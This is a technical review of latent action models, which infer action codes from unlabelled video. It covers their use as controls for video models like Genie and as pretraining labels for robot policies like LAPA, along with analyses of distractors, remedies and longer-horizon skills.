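The model has two parts. The inverse dynamics model receives an earlier and a later observation and outputs the code, z. The forward dynamics model receives the earlier observation and the code, and predicts the later observation. Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, trained the two together to minimise the squared error of the prediction:

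z_t = IDM(o_{t−1}, o_t, o_{t+1})

ô_{t+1} = FDM(o_{t−1}, o_t, z_t)

L = ‖ô_{t+1} − o_{t+1}‖²

Here o_t is the observation at step t, and ô_{t+1} is the prediction of the next one. The loss contains no action labels.

The code z has to be too small to hold a whole frame. Otherwise, the inverse model could copy the later frame into z and the forward model could copy it back out, which would bring the loss to zero but make z no more useful than the frame itself. Since the forward model already has the earlier frame, the best use of a small code is to describe how the later frame differs from it.

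Suppose we film the agent in the grid world without recording its moves. Two successive frames differ only in the agent's position. The forward model can copy the walls and colours from the earlier frame, so it only needs the direction of the step. A code with four possible values is enough for a perfect prediction. If the code had 49 values, one for each square of a seven-by-seven grid, the inverse model could encode the agent's new position instead, and a step to the left would get a different code on every square.

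Even a code with four values doesn't have to match the four moves. Code 1 could mean "left" on one square and "up" on the next, and the loss would still be zero if the forward model had learned which meaning applied where. Training tends to produce consistent codes, though, because one rule for the whole grid is easier to learn than a separate rule for each square. The code can also record changes that the agent didn't cause, such as camera shake or someone walking past.

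### Discrete and continuous codes

Many latent action models use a discrete code, which they get by vector quantization. The inverse model first outputs an ordinary vector e. The model then replaces e with the nearest vector in a codebook, a short learned list c_1, …, c_m, and passes only that entry to the forward model:

z = c_i, where i = argmin_j ‖e − c_j‖²

Picking the nearest codebook entry is discontinuous, so it has no useful gradient. Training therefore uses the gradient at z as the gradient at e. Schmidt and Jiang also added a penalty of 0.05 times the squared distance between e and its codebook entry, to keep the two close.

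One pick from a codebook with m entries can carry at most log₂ m bits. With eight entries the limit is three bits, whereas an uncompressed colour image of 160 by 90 pixels takes about 346,000 bits. A model can also pick several entries for each transition. Four picks from eight entries give 8^4 = 4,096 possible codes, or 12 bits.

A continuous code is a short list of real numbers. It can distinguish a 3 cm movement of a robot's hand from a 4 cm one, whereas a small codebook may map both to the same entry. In its survey of earlier work, *ReLAP* (2026) reports that continuous codes help capture fine-grained motion. But the number of dimensions doesn't firmly limit how much information the code carries, since a single real number can in principle hold any amount. Discrete codes also suit policies built from language models, which already predict tokens from a fixed list.

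Schmidt and Jiang tested what quantization contributes by removing it. The forward model then predicted the next frame considerably better, but the policy they trained on the codes performed worse. Some of the information that helps a network predict a frame evidently doesn't help in choosing an action, so a lower prediction loss isn't evidence of better latent actions.

### From simple control tasks to robot video

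One early method had no inverse model. Edwards, Sahni and colleagues (2018), in *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation*, trained a forward model, G, to predict one change in state for each possible code. They penalised only the prediction closest to the actual change, Δ_t = s_{t+1} − s_t:

L_min = min_z ‖Δ_t − G(s_t, z)‖²

If the loss had penalised every prediction, they would all have converged on the average change. With this loss, one code can come to stand for "moves left" and another for "moves right". A second network learned how likely each code was in each state, which made it a policy over codes. The agent then tried real actions in the environment and matched each one to the code whose predicted change was closest to the result.

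They called the method ILPO and tested it on three small control tasks. For each task, they gave it 50,000 observations of an expert and two or three codes, one per real action. The agent matched the expert after fewer than 100 steps of practice on two tasks, balancing a pole and swinging up a jointed arm, but fell short on the third, driving a car up a hill. It also fell short on single levels of CoinRun, a platform game that the agent sees as images, where the researchers used 1,000 expert episodes and five codes. In some CoinRun runs, the agent never learned to play.

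When Schmidt and Jiang trained ILPO on many CoinRun levels at once, it used only a few of its codes. Their method, LAPO, added the inverse model, which infers the code for each transition directly. They tested it on the 16 games of the Procgen benchmark, using about 8 million frames of play by expert agents. In many games, the codes formed clusters that matched the real actions. In others, mostly those where the view follows the player, the clusters were fragmented because the codes also had to represent the scenery coming into view.

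They then trained a policy to predict the codes and fine-tuned its last layers with rewards. After 4 million frames of practice, the policy matched the expert's score on average, while an agent trained from scratch with the same reinforcement learning algorithm reached 44% of it. That comparison mostly measures the value of learning from expert videos, which the second agent didn't have.

Schmidt and Jiang froze the policy and used labelled transitions to train a small network to translate its codes into real actions. With fewer than 256 labelled transitions, the translated policy matched the agent that had trained for 4 million frames. The network received only the code, not the image, so this could work only if the codes already grouped transitions roughly by action. Adding more labels eventually stopped helping, probably because the same code sometimes stood for different actions in different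 situations.

LAPO trains its policy to predict each code by minimizing squared error. If an expert goes left half the time and right the other half in the same situation, the policy's best prediction is the average of the two codes, which may represent neither move. *LAFP* (2026) instead uses flow matching, which learns a whole distribution, and had the best average score in its comparison on the 16 Procgen games. It scored 97.2% on Heist, against 83.4% for an earlier latent-action method, but only 28.2% on Dodgeball, against 35.0%.

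Two projects moved from small simulated datasets to much larger and more varied video. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trained the model in *Genie* on 30,000 hours of platform-game footage from the internet, using only eight latent action codes. Ye, Jang and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to robot arms in *Latent Action Pretraining from Videos* (LAPA).

| Method | Training video | Choices per transition | Possible codes |
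|---|---|---|---|
| ILPO (Edwards and colleagues) | Control tasks, CoinRun | 1 | 2 to 5 |
| LAPO (Schmidt and Jiang) | 16 Procgen games | 8, each from 64 entries | about 2.8 × 10^14 |
| Genie (Bruce and colleagues) | Platform games | 1 | 8 |
| LAPA (Ye and colleagues) | Robot demonstrations or human videos | 4, each from 8 entries | 4,096 in most experiments |

LAPO has millions of times as many possible codes as its dataset has frames, so a limit on the number of codes can't explain why they clustered by action. A more likely reason is that both networks learn more easily when similar transitions have similar codes.

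### Codes as controls for a video model

Users cannot control what happens in a video model trained only to predict the next frame, so Genie uses latent actions as controls. The inverse model assigns one of the eight codes to every transition in the training footage. A separate, much larger forward model, with about 10 billion parameters, trains alongside it and learns to predict the next frame from the previous frames and the codes.

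After training, the inverse model is no longer needed. A player supplies a starting image, such as a sketch or a photograph, and picks a code from 0 to 7. The model generates the next frame, and the player picks again. The player doesn't know at first what each code does, but its effect stays the same across images, so the player can learn the codes like the buttons on an unfamiliar controller. A smaller model, trained on robot video without using its action labels, learned codes that moved the arm down, up or left from different starting images.

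To measure how much the codes control the video, Bruce and colleagues generated each clip twice, once with codes inferred from the real video and once with random codes, and compared both versions with the real frames. They measured similarity by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when two images are more alike. After four frames, the version with inferred codes scored 1.91 higher when the inverse model worked from raw pixels, but only 1.33 higher when it worked from compressed images, which had probably lost some detail about movement. These differences show that the codes affect the video, but not that each code stands for an action a player could take.

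*Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments* (2025) compared learned action codes with real actions, using two otherwise identical versions of a reimplemented Genie on CoinRun. One version inferred its codes from video, and the other received the game's actual actions. The learned codes covered all seven actions in the game, but the version with real actions produced better images and followed its controls more closely. Latent actions are therefore mainly useful for video without recorded actions.

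The original Genie had a memory of only 16 frames and generated about one frame per second. By 2025, Genie 3 could generate 720p video at 24 frames per second that stayed coherent for minutes, according to the survey *From Masks to Worlds* (2025).

### From a clip to a robot's movement

The second use of the codes is as labels for training a policy, which LAPA does in three stages. Suppose a clip shows a person reaching for a cup, with the caption "pick up the cup".

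1. **Labelling the clip.** The inverse model takes one frame and another from a fixed number of steps later. The hand has moved down and to the left, and the model outputs the code [1, 1, 3, 2]. (In Ye and colleagues' model trained on robot videos, this code moved the arm down and left in the predicted image, whichever robot was in the picture.)
2. **Pretraining the policy.** A vision-language model with seven billion parameters receives the first frame and the caption, and learns to predict 1, 1, 3, 2. It does the same for every other transition in the dataset. It can now predict which visible changes lead towards picking up a cup, but a robot can't execute a code.
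3. **Fine-tuning on labelled data.** Ye and colleagues remove the layer that outputs codes and add a new one that outputs motor commands. They train the model on a small set of robot demonstrations. In one of these, the cup might be below and to the left of the gripper, and the recorded command might be "2 cm left, 3 cm down, keep the gripper open". They divide the range of each number in the command into bins, so the model can predict the command as a series of discrete choices.

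The policy takes the current camera image and the instruction and predicts a bin for each number. The robot converts the bins into a small movement and carries it out, then the cycle repeats with a new image.

The finished LAPA policy no longer outputs codes. It retains what it learned from video only in its weights, so nobody can control the robot by picking a code, as a player does in Genie. Bruce and colleagues kept the codes when they trained a policy for CoinRun. They used Genie's inverse model to label expert videos, trained a policy to predict the codes, and mapped each code to a real action. With only 200 labelled samples for the mapping, the policy did as well as one trained on the expert's real actions, although Genie had almost certainly never trained on CoinRun.

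A policy can also use codes inferred from generated video. In *From Imagined Futures to Executable Actions*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply inverse dynamics models to the future frames that a video generator predicts for the robot.

### How much the pretraining helps

Ye and colleagues compared LAPA with the same vision-language model fine-tuned on the same robot data but without latent pretraining. In Language Table, a simulation in which a robot arm pushes blocks, they pretrained on 181,000 unlabelled trajectories and fine-tuned on 1,000 labelled ones. Pretraining raised success on familiar objects from 15.6% to 62.0%. A model that had the real actions for all the pretraining data reached 77.0%.

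The model without pretraining was not trained on those 181,000 trajectories, so part of the gain could come from training on more video of the task, regardless of how the actions were labelled. A better control is VPT, an older method tested with the same vision-language model and video as LAPA. VPT trains an inverse model on the labelled data and uses it to guess the real actions in the unlabelled video. With 1,000 labelled trajectories, VPT reached 44.0%, well below LAPA. With 7,000, all from one kind of task, VPT nearly matched LAPA on familiar objects (72.0% against 73.2%) and beat it on new ones. The benefit specific to latent actions therefore seems largest when labels are scarce.

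They also tested a real Franka arm on three tasks, putting objects in a sink, covering them with a towel and knocking them over, with 150 labelled demonstrations for each. Each model had 54 attempts, with partial credit:

| Pretraining | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| 220,000 videos of people handling objects, latent actions | 34.0% |
| Bridge robot data, real actions | 32.6% |
| Bridge robot data, latent actions | 36.8% |
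| Larger Open-X robot data, latent actions | 50.1% |

Human video alone therefore helped about as much as the labelled Bridge data, which comes from a different robot, the WidowX. Ye and colleagues suggest that pretraining on real actions makes a policy too specific to the robot that recorded them. But real and latent actions on the Bridge data differ by only about four percentage points, which is too little to show whether they are right with 54 attempts.

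LAPA pretrained on Open-X also beat OpenVLA, which used the real actions from that dataset and scored 43.9%. The two have different underlying models, so the codes may not explain the difference. OpenVLA did better on the sink task. LAPA reached the object more often, in 83% of attempts against 67%, but often closed its gripper too early. A code that summarises the visible change between two frames may be too coarse for grasping, where small timing errors matter.

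### Robot systems in 2026

In *GeoLAM*, Xie, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained the inverse model on 19,860 hours of human video alone, without labels for hand positions. About half of the footage came from a single collection filmed from the camera wearer's point of view. They then froze the model so that training on robot demonstrations couldn't change its codes.

GeoLAM's code is continuous, with four vectors that each pass through a bottleneck of 32 numbers. The inverse model receives the difference between features of the two frames, which come from a network pretrained to estimate depth and shape. The loss has two terms:

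L = λ_pixel · L_pixel + λ_geo · L_geo

The first is the usual squared error in the predicted later frame. For the second, a small network predicts from the code how far parts of the scene moved in three dimensions, how they shifted across the image and how their surfaces turned. Another pretrained network, needed only during this stage, supplies the targets. Xie and colleagues subtract the median shift across the image from their targets, which partly corrects for camera movement, a common problem in footage from head-mounted cameras.

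LARYBench trains probes to read robot movements and types of action from latent codes. On this benchmark, GeoLAM's average squared error for movement was 0.29, compared with 0.97 for LAPA and 0.60 for the best of the other earlier models. Without the second loss term, GeoLAM's error rose to 0.46. Codes learned from human hands therefore carry a good deal of information about robot movements, though probes don't measure how much this helps a policy.

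For control, Xie and colleagues trained a policy to generate a latent action together with the next 32 motor commands. The nearest comparison is Fast-WAM, a policy with a similar design but no latent actions. On the simulated LIBERO tasks, GeoLAM's policy succeeded 98.5% of the time, against 97.6% for Fast-WAM. On RoboTwin 2.0, a set of two-armed tasks, the success rates were 92.6% and 91.8%. With both policies above 90%, these tests leave little room for improvement.

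They also trained both policies to put a bowl on a plate with a real arm, using 100 labelled demonstrations. In familiar conditions, each succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. With a new bowl or a changed background, GeoLAM's policy succeeded in 18 of 20 and Fast-WAM in 13. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise about one time in eight. Xie and colleagues' ablations change how the inverse model learns but never remove latent actions from the policy, so it remains uncertain how much those actions contribute to control.

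*WALA* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison, using a baseline policy that had the same vision-language model and robot demonstrations as the full system but learned only from the motor commands. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks in RoboCasa, the full system did consistently better with the same amount of labelled data. Its success rate rose further when the researchers kept 10% of the labelled demonstrations and added more recordings as plain video. With all 1,000 labelled demonstrations per task, it reached 75.2%, five percentage points above the best earlier result.

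WALA uses a wide code of 32 vectors with 1,024 numbers each, or 32,768 numbers in all, to summarise the changes across four future frames. Liu and colleagues instead keep the scenery out by making the model predict only the differences from the current frame in depth and in the features of a pretrained vision network. Unlike LAPA's, WALA's finished policy still produces latent actions, and the part that outputs motor commands receives only these. But training on robot demonstrations also shapes the latent actions, and the full system has an extra objective of predicting how the scene will change. The comparison shows that the full system helps, but it doesn't separate the effect of the codes from that of the extra objective.

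At the other extreme, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RepWAM*, use a code of just four numbers. Their forward model turns the code into instructions for moving image features from one part of the frame to another, plus a correction for changes that movement can't explain:

f̂_{t+1} = K_t · f_t + δ_t

Here f_t contains the features of the current frame, and the forward model computes K_t and δ_t from f_t and the code. On a real two-armed robot, their larger policy pushed a drawer and put a block inside it in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 5 for π0.5. Their policy needed only 50 demonstrations of the task, but it had already trained on a large collection of robot recordings with motor commands, so the result provides little evidence about how well latent actions work when labels are scarce.

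All three systems infer their codes from short stretches of video. GeoLAM, for example, trains on pairs of frames taken 5 to 20 frames apart, which is long enough to cover part of a reach but usually not a whole task such as putting a bowl on a plate.

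## Tests of whether latent actions stand for real actions

A latent action model's loss does not distinguish between a robot's moving arm, a shaking camera and a person walking past. If the passer-by accounts for most of the change between frames, the code may encode the passer-by's movement, and a policy trained to predict such codes will learn little about how to act.

### What a linear model learns

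Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, analysed a version of the model that is simple enough to solve exactly. The next observation is

o′ = o + q + e

where o is the current observation, q is the controllable change (the effect of the agent's action) and e is every other change. The inverse and forward models are both linear:

z = C·o + D·o′

ô′ = A·o + B·z

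Substituting the first equation into the other two gives the prediction error:

o′ − ô′ = (I − A − BC − BD)·o + (I − BD)·(q + e)

Suppose that q + e is uncorrelated with o. The average squared error then splits into one part for o and another for q + e. Setting A = I − BC − BD removes the first part, which leaves

L = E‖(I − BD)(q + e)‖²

The product BD maps q + e to the code and back, so it can keep only as many directions as the code has numbers. The loss is lowest when it keeps the directions in which q + e varies most. Principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, finds these directions. The remaining loss is the total variance in the directions left out.

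For example, suppose the agent's action changes the observation along one axis with variance 1, and a passer-by changes it along another with variance 4. If the code is a single number, recording the action leaves a loss of 4, while recording the passer-by leaves a loss of 1. Training therefore produces a code that ignores the action. A code with two numbers can record both and bring the loss to zero, but the loss does not separate the action from the passer-by.

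Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with eight dimensions of action and eight of outside influence. The code recorded the action first when the outside changes had a quarter of the variance of the controllable ones, but it recorded the outside changes first when they had four times the variance. In that second case, no code size captured the action without also capturing outside changes. Independent noise in every direction, such as noise from a camera sensor, did little harm because it adds the same variance to each direction and so doesn't change their order.

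The result also explains why latent actions can work. If e is zero and the code has at least as many dimensions as the action, the code captures the action completely without labels. Footage from a simple game with a fixed view comes close to this. In ordinary video, a small camera movement changes nearly every pixel, while a closing gripper changes only a few.

### Predictable experts and other complications

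Demonstrations usually break the assumption that the current observation is uncorrelated with what happens next. Suppose an expert in the grid world always goes left from a certain square. The forward model can learn to predict that step from the frame alone, so the code doesn't need to record it. Zhang and colleagues split the policy into a part that depends on the observation and a random part, and showed that the forward model can predict the first part, so the code only needs to record the second. The more predictable the policy was, the less information their codes contained about its actions. They recommend training on more varied, exploratory behaviour, but people mostly use the method to imitate experts.

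The same problem arises outside the linear model. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, trained neural networks with a five-entry codebook on a four-by-four grid. A square followed a fixed path through the top three rows while the pixels in the bottom row flickered at random. The current frame always determined the square's next move, so the codes could describe something else. As the flicker became stronger, they described more of the bottom row.

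The code z may also contain parts of the current observation o. The loss doesn't penalize this, because the forward model already has o and can cancel any trace of it in z. The same movement can therefore get different codes in different scenes. Data augmentation can prevent this. Zhang and colleagues add one random vector to both inputs of the inverse model, and another to both the forward model's input and its target. They prove that, in the linear model, this forces z = D(q + e), so the absence of change has the same code in every scene. With real images, random crops serve the same purpose. Augmentation removes the scenery from the code but not the passer-by, because e is still in the formula.

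To keep the passer-by out of the code, Zhang and colleagues add an action-prediction head, a linear layer that predicts the true action from the code wherever a label is available. If the head's error counts w times as much as the error in the predicted frame in the two-axis example, a one-number code that records the passer-by has a loss of 1 + w, because it contains no information about the action, which has variance 1. A code that records the action still has a loss of 4, so training favors the action once w is above 3. Their proof that the head removes all the noise covers only the limit in which w grows without bound. In simulation, however, labels for 1% of the samples were enough, even when outside changes would otherwise have dominated the code.

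### Experiments with visual distractors

Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, studied the problem on four simulated tasks, such as making a cheetah run and a humanoid walk. For each task, they recorded 5,000 expert runs and added background videos, a shaking camera and changes in the body's colour. A policy trained on all the true actions still recovered most of the expert's performance, so the distractors hadn't hidden the information a policy needs. A much worse result with latent actions would therefore suggest a problem with the codes. The researchers scored each method as a fraction of the performance of the policy trained on all the true actions.

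Schmidt and Jiang's method, LAPO, did worse than imitating the few labelled runs. Nikulin and colleagues then removed its quantization and widened its code from 128 numbers to 8,192, which left room for the action alongside the distractors. They also made the model predict compact features instead of pixels, let the inverse model compare frames up to ten steps apart, and used augmentation. Together, these changes cut the error of linear probes for the true action by a factor of about eight.

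The resulting policies improved much less. Their performance at most doubled, and they did only slightly better than policies trained on the labelled runs alone. A likely reason is that a probe can pick the action out of a wide code, but a policy has to predict the whole code. In the two-axis example, the passer-by accounts for four-fifths of the variance in a code that records both changes.

Action labels usually serve only to translate finished codes into motor commands. Nikulin and colleagues then used them earlier, to train the codes to predict the true actions. With labels for about 2.5% of the data, this raised performance 4.2-fold on average, to a score of 0.44. It also made compact codes practical. Cutting the code from 8,192 numbers to 64 reduced performance by 16% in the version trained with labels and by 63% in the version trained without them.

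These gains came from labels for the same body as in the unlabelled video. The researchers also learned codes from three of the bodies and used labels from the fourth. Adding the labels during code learning still helped, but the final policy was no better than one trained from scratch on the labels. This is discouraging for plans to learn from human video and then fine-tune on a robot, although the simulated bodies were very different and the dataset was small by current standards.

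### Information that leaks from the next frame

Lee and colleagues proved that, in the linear model, a code that leaves out the background can never reach the lowest possible loss if the background varies unpredictably in every direction of the observation space. The forward model receives the current frame, but a background change, such as a passer-by's new position, appears only in the next frame and can reach the forward model only through the code. Training the same model for longer therefore wouldn't keep the background out of the code.

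They looked for this leakage in LAPA, the robot model of Ye and colleagues, using recordings in which a second robot body had replaced the original and made the same movements. They gave the inverse model a current frame with the original robot and a next frame with the replacement, then gave the forward model the resulting code and the same current frame. The predicted frame showed a robot that looked like the replacement, whereas a code that described only movement would have made the original robot move. The prediction's similarity to the correct frame was 7.3 decibels below the model's normal score, while its similarity to the frame with the replacement was 1.9 decibels below the normal score for that robot.

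The test shows that LAPA's code can carry information about a robot's appearance. But the test used an unusual input, in which the robot's body changed between the two frames, and the model was trained to encode whatever changed. In ordinary video the robot looks the same in both frames, so the code may carry much less information about its appearance. The code is also too small to store a picture, though it could still specify which kind of robot the forward model should draw.

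Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, tested whether the code copies the entire next frame by joining the beginning of one video to the end of another. A model that copied whole frames into its code would predict the first frame after the cut as easily as any other. In every model they tested, the prediction error at least roughly doubled at the cut, which suggests that the codes did not copy whole frames. This is compatible with Lee and colleagues' result, because a code can leak some information about the next frame without containing all of it.

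### Codes learned from unconstrained video

Garrido and colleagues trained a latent action model on a large set of YouTube videos, in which people dance, cars drive into view and cameras move. The model predicted features from a frozen video network, V-JEPA 2, instead of pixels. They compared three ways of limiting the latent action code: quantization, added noise, and a penalty that pushes most of its numbers towards zero. Even with up to 32,768 codebook entries, quantized codes improved prediction only slightly over a model with no code. When a man walked into a room, the model predicted a vague blob with quantized codes but showed him entering with continuous ones.

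To test whether codes transfer between scenes, the researchers inferred them from video A and applied them to an unrelated video B. They then inferred codes from the generated version of B and applied those to A. If the movement had been lost in B, the final prediction of A would be poor. On videos of human activities, the error rose by 30% to 34% for the least restricted continuous codes, 13% to 20% for the most restricted ones, and 3% to 7% for quantized codes. The increase was smallest for quantized codes partly because they carried little information in the first place, and their error after the transfer was still higher than that of the least restricted continuous codes.

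In one demonstration, codes from a man walking left made a flying ball stop and move left. In another, the researchers applied a walking man's codes to a scene with two people, and only the person closest to the man's position in the image began to move. The codes therefore seem to mean something like "whatever is here moves left". They transfer between scenes, but they describe movement relative to the camera rather than what a particular agent does. A code for a camera movement might also pass the transfer test, since a camera can move in any scene.

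Garrido and colleagues trained a small controller on labelled recordings to translate a motor command and the current view into a code. Without the view, the controller learned to output a code that produced no movement, plausibly because the same command moves an arm in different directions on screen depending on the camera's position. They then planned by using the video model to predict the outcome of many command sequences and choosing the one that ended closest to an image of the goal.

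For a real robot arm, they compared these plans with recorded movements lasting less than a second. The best version missed the recorded displacement by 0.10 metres on average. A similar model trained with real actions missed by 0.15 metres, and the best model trained with real actions missed by 0.05. This is good evidence that codes learned from YouTube contain enough information to predict the effects of simple arm movements. The labelled controller still had to match the arm's commands to these codes.

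### Which remedies still work without labels

Lee and colleagues compared four ways of directing the code towards the agent. One uses visual features that respond weakly to the background. In the two-axis example, a one-number code would record the action if the features reduced the passer-by's variance from 4 to below 1. DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, often responds mainly to the objects in a scene.

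Another remedy is to train on paired recordings of the same movement, for example from two cameras. The model infers a code from one recording and uses it to predict the next frame of the other, so training favours information that both recordings share. This should keep changes visible to only one camera out of the code, but the code could still include the movement of a passer-by visible to both.

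Optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the image moves, can replace action labels as a prediction target. It is fairly insensitive to colour and lighting, but a passer-by or a moving camera also produces flow, so the target may need a correction for camera movement like GeoLAM's.

The fourth remedy is to predict the true actions. Lee and colleagues tested all four on a simulated cheetah with changing colours and viewpoints, and three of them on real robot recordings. On the robot data, they measured how well a linear map could predict the robot hand's movement from the code. An error of 1 means the map does no better than always guessing the average movement.

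| Remedy | Cheetah policy's normalized return | Error in robot hand's movement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| Less sensitive visual features | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Paired recordings | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Optical flow | 0.18 | not tested |
| Action labels | 0.15 | 0.12 |

(For the cheetah, the visual features came from an encoder trained alongside the latent action model. For the robot they came from DINOv2.)

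All four remedies roughly tripled the cheetah's return, but it remained low, and the remedies differed too little to rank confidently. Action labels did by far the best on the robot data, but that comparison favours them because the codes trained with labels had already been trained to predict the actions that the linear map was reading. In the test with swapped robots, all three remedies brought the prediction closer to the original robot than to the replacement.

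*LAFP* surveys two further approaches. UniVLA combines DINOv2 features with language descriptions of the task, and villa-X trains its codes to predict the robot's state and actions. *LAFP*, like the baseline it compares against, uses action labels for about 10% of transitions while learning its codes. How much these labels helped depended on how the policy used the codes. Averaged over the 16 Procgen games, adding the labels raised success by 10.3 percentage points with *LAFP*'s policy, but by only 1.2 with a baseline policy that imitated the codes directly and was then fine-tuned.

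These remedies differ in how much labelling they require. Training on true actions is partly supervised learning, even if only 1% or 2.5% of the data has labels. Predicting a robot's state is similar, since the state comes from the robot's own sensors and isn't included in internet video. Language supervision needs no motor commands, but somebody has to describe the task. It is best classed as weak supervision, because an instruction such as "pick up the cup" doesn't specify how the hand should move.

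Methods that use pretrained features or optical flow still need no action labels, because existing networks can compute both from any video. Methods that use paired recordings don't need them either, but few internet videos have a synchronized second view. These methods' results suggest that the title of Nikulin and colleagues' paper is too strong if "supervision" means action labels. The paper itself allows for other kinds of supervision, such as hand tracking in video filmed from the wearer's point of view.

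Researchers can also use action labels indirectly, when they choose a model's settings. Nikulin and colleagues tuned even the latent action models they trained without labels by checking how well probes recovered the true actions, so their results are closer to an upper bound than to what a team with only video could expect. Prediction error can't replace labels for this tuning, as Schmidt and Jiang's test without quantization had already suggested. In Garrido and colleagues' experiments, the models that best predicted ordinary video were not the ones that best predicted the effects of real commands.

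## From single transitions to extended skills in video

Picking up a cup involves a reach, a grasp and a lift, and the length of each varies from video to video. Latent actions don't adjust to this variation, because researchers fix the gap between the two frames in advance. With a gap of one second, if a reach takes 1.3 seconds, the second latent action covers both the end of the reach and the start of the grasp. If a slower person takes three seconds, the reach is split into three latent actions.

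The gaps are usually short. *UniVLA* (2025) sets its gap to about one second, adjusting the number of frames to each dataset's frame rate. The codes in *ReLAP* cover 0.4 seconds each, and those in *Chain of World* (2026) cover about two seconds. In *WALA*, one code summarises about 1.6 seconds, but the researchers used a shorter span for some videos with fast hand movements so that one code wouldn't cover too much of the task.

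A latent action only records what changed between frames. Unlike an option, it has no policy or termination condition, so it ends after a set number of frames even if a hand reaching for a cup hasn't got there yet. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) call the 20-frame codes in *UniSkill* low-level skills rather than full tasks. By following a sequence of codes from a video of a person, their robot could still carry out combinations of tasks it had learned separately, though the video supplied the order and timing.

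### Longer gaps and chains of codes

The simplest way to cover more time is to lengthen the gap between frames. *LARY* (2026) tested how well robot actions could be predicted from codes that spanned 5, 15 or 30 frames. The error stayed fairly stable for latent action models, but it rose from 0.04 at 5 frames to 0.62 at 30 with features from FLUX.2-dev, an image generator used for comparison. Latent actions can therefore describe longer movements, but longer spans don't always improve control. In *Chain of World*, the policy worked best when it predicted 10 actions at a time. It did worse with 20 or more, especially on long tasks, because the future became too uncertain. *HiLo-WAM* (2026), which processes slow changes separately from fast ones, found a similar optimum. Spacing the frames for the slow changes four times as far apart raised success from 92.3% to 93.7%, but spacing them even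 further apart did not help.

*ReLAP* keeps the gap short and trains four consecutive codes to work together. An ordinary latent action model receives the real earlier frame for every prediction, so a small error in one code has no effect on the next. *ReLAP* adds a second loss, for which the forward model starts from the features of the first real frame, f_0, and then has to build on its own predictions:

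f̂_0 = f_0

f̂_{t+1} = F(f̂_t, z_t), for t = 0, 1, 2, 3

Suppose the first code describes a reach and the second a grasp. If the first leaves the predicted hand a little to the left of the cup, the predicted grasp will be wrong too. The error in the later frame then helps correct the earlier code.

The order of the trained codes matters, but only slightly. On held-out robot video, reversing the four codes raised the prediction error by 4.0%, while replacing them with the dataset's average code raised it by 34.8%. Most of the clip-specific information in the codes, such as the general direction of movement, therefore seems to apply to the whole 1.6-second clip. A linear map from each code explained 36.0% of the variation in the robot's actions during the same 0.4-second step, and 22.5% during the clip's other steps. Each code is therefore partly specific to its own step, but *ReLAP* has no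 way to mark where a reach ends. On LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated tasks with several stages each, its policy succeeded 95.2% of the time, its lowest score across the four LIBERO suites. There was no comparison policy trained without the second loss, so the contribution of the chained predictions to control is unknown.

Another approach makes the codes add up. If z(a→b) is the code for the change from frame a to frame b, the training encourages

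z(a→b) + z(b→c) = z(a→c)

*Learning Additively Compositional Latent Actions for Embodied AI* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule over short stretches to make the codes reflect how far things move. *ALAM* (2026) applies a similar rule, and its video predictions from the sum of two codes looked close to those from the single code for the longer stretch. The rule connects short and long stretches of time, but a sum is a poor description of a skill because it doesn't depend on the order of its parts. Also, if a robot wipes a table and returns to where it started, the codes should add up to zero.

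Liang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *FreshVLA*, represent two time scales. Their model divides a window of 36 frames into a few roughly equal intervals and encodes the change across each one. It then subtracts this slow component from the frame-by-frame changes and encodes the remainder, which contains details such as small adjustments to a grasp. The resulting policy reached 98.0% on LIBERO-Long. But because the intervals are evenly spaced, they need not end when the robot grasps or releases an object. In *Multi-View Latent Action Pretraining for Cross-Embodiment Robot Learning from Videos* (2026), a policy first predicts a plan made of several codes and then the actions to carry it out. Each code covers the same number of frames, so it need not end at such events either.

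*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) comes closer to options by adding subgoals. A high-level planner searches for a sequence of macro-actions that leads to the goal, where each macro-action is a learned code for a longer stretch of behaviour. The predicted state after the first macro-action becomes the subgoal for a second planner, which searches for individual actions that reach it.

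### Cutting a video into chunks

*Hierarchical Latent Action Model* (Kim, Pinto and Kim, 2026) introduces HiLAM, a system whose units vary in length. UniSkill's pretrained inverse model first turns a video into a long series of short codes. A second network then learns to predict the next code while dividing the series into chunks, using a method from an existing architecture, H-Net.

The second network first computes a feature vector for each code. From these vectors it derives a query q and a key k, both scaled to length 1, and compares each code with the one before:

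p_t = (1 − q_{t−1} · k_t) / 2

The product q_{t−1} · k_t measures similarity and ranges from −1 to 1. A new chunk starts wherever p_t is at least 0.5, which means a similarity of zero or less. If the similarity is 0.9, as it might be in the middle of a steady reach, p_t is 0.05 and the chunk continues. If the similarity is −0.2, perhaps because the hand has stopped and begun to close, p_t is 0.6 and a new chunk starts.

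For each chunk, the network keeps only the feature vector of the first code. A larger network processes this shorter series, and a decoder expands the result to the original length and predicts the next short code. HiLAM chunks the series twice, so the second level has fewer and usually longer chunks than the first. Kim, Pinto and Kim call the vectors that represent these chunks latent skills.

The loss has three parts:

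L = L_latent + λ_rec · L_rec + λ_ratio · L_ratio

L_latent is the error in the predicted code, and L_rec is the error in a video frame generated from that code. L_ratio controls the average chunk length to prevent degenerate solutions like option-critic's, such as a cut at every code or no cuts at all. The model learns where to cut, but the researchers partly determine the number of cuts through L_ratio.

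Since the network's task is to predict what comes next, the vector at the start of a chunk can't contain information from the codes that follow, so it is more like a forecast of the chunk than a summary. The rule also responds to changes in movement, which may not coincide with reaching a subgoal. If the arm swerves around an obstacle on its way to a cup, the network might start a new chunk even though the robot is still heading for the cup.

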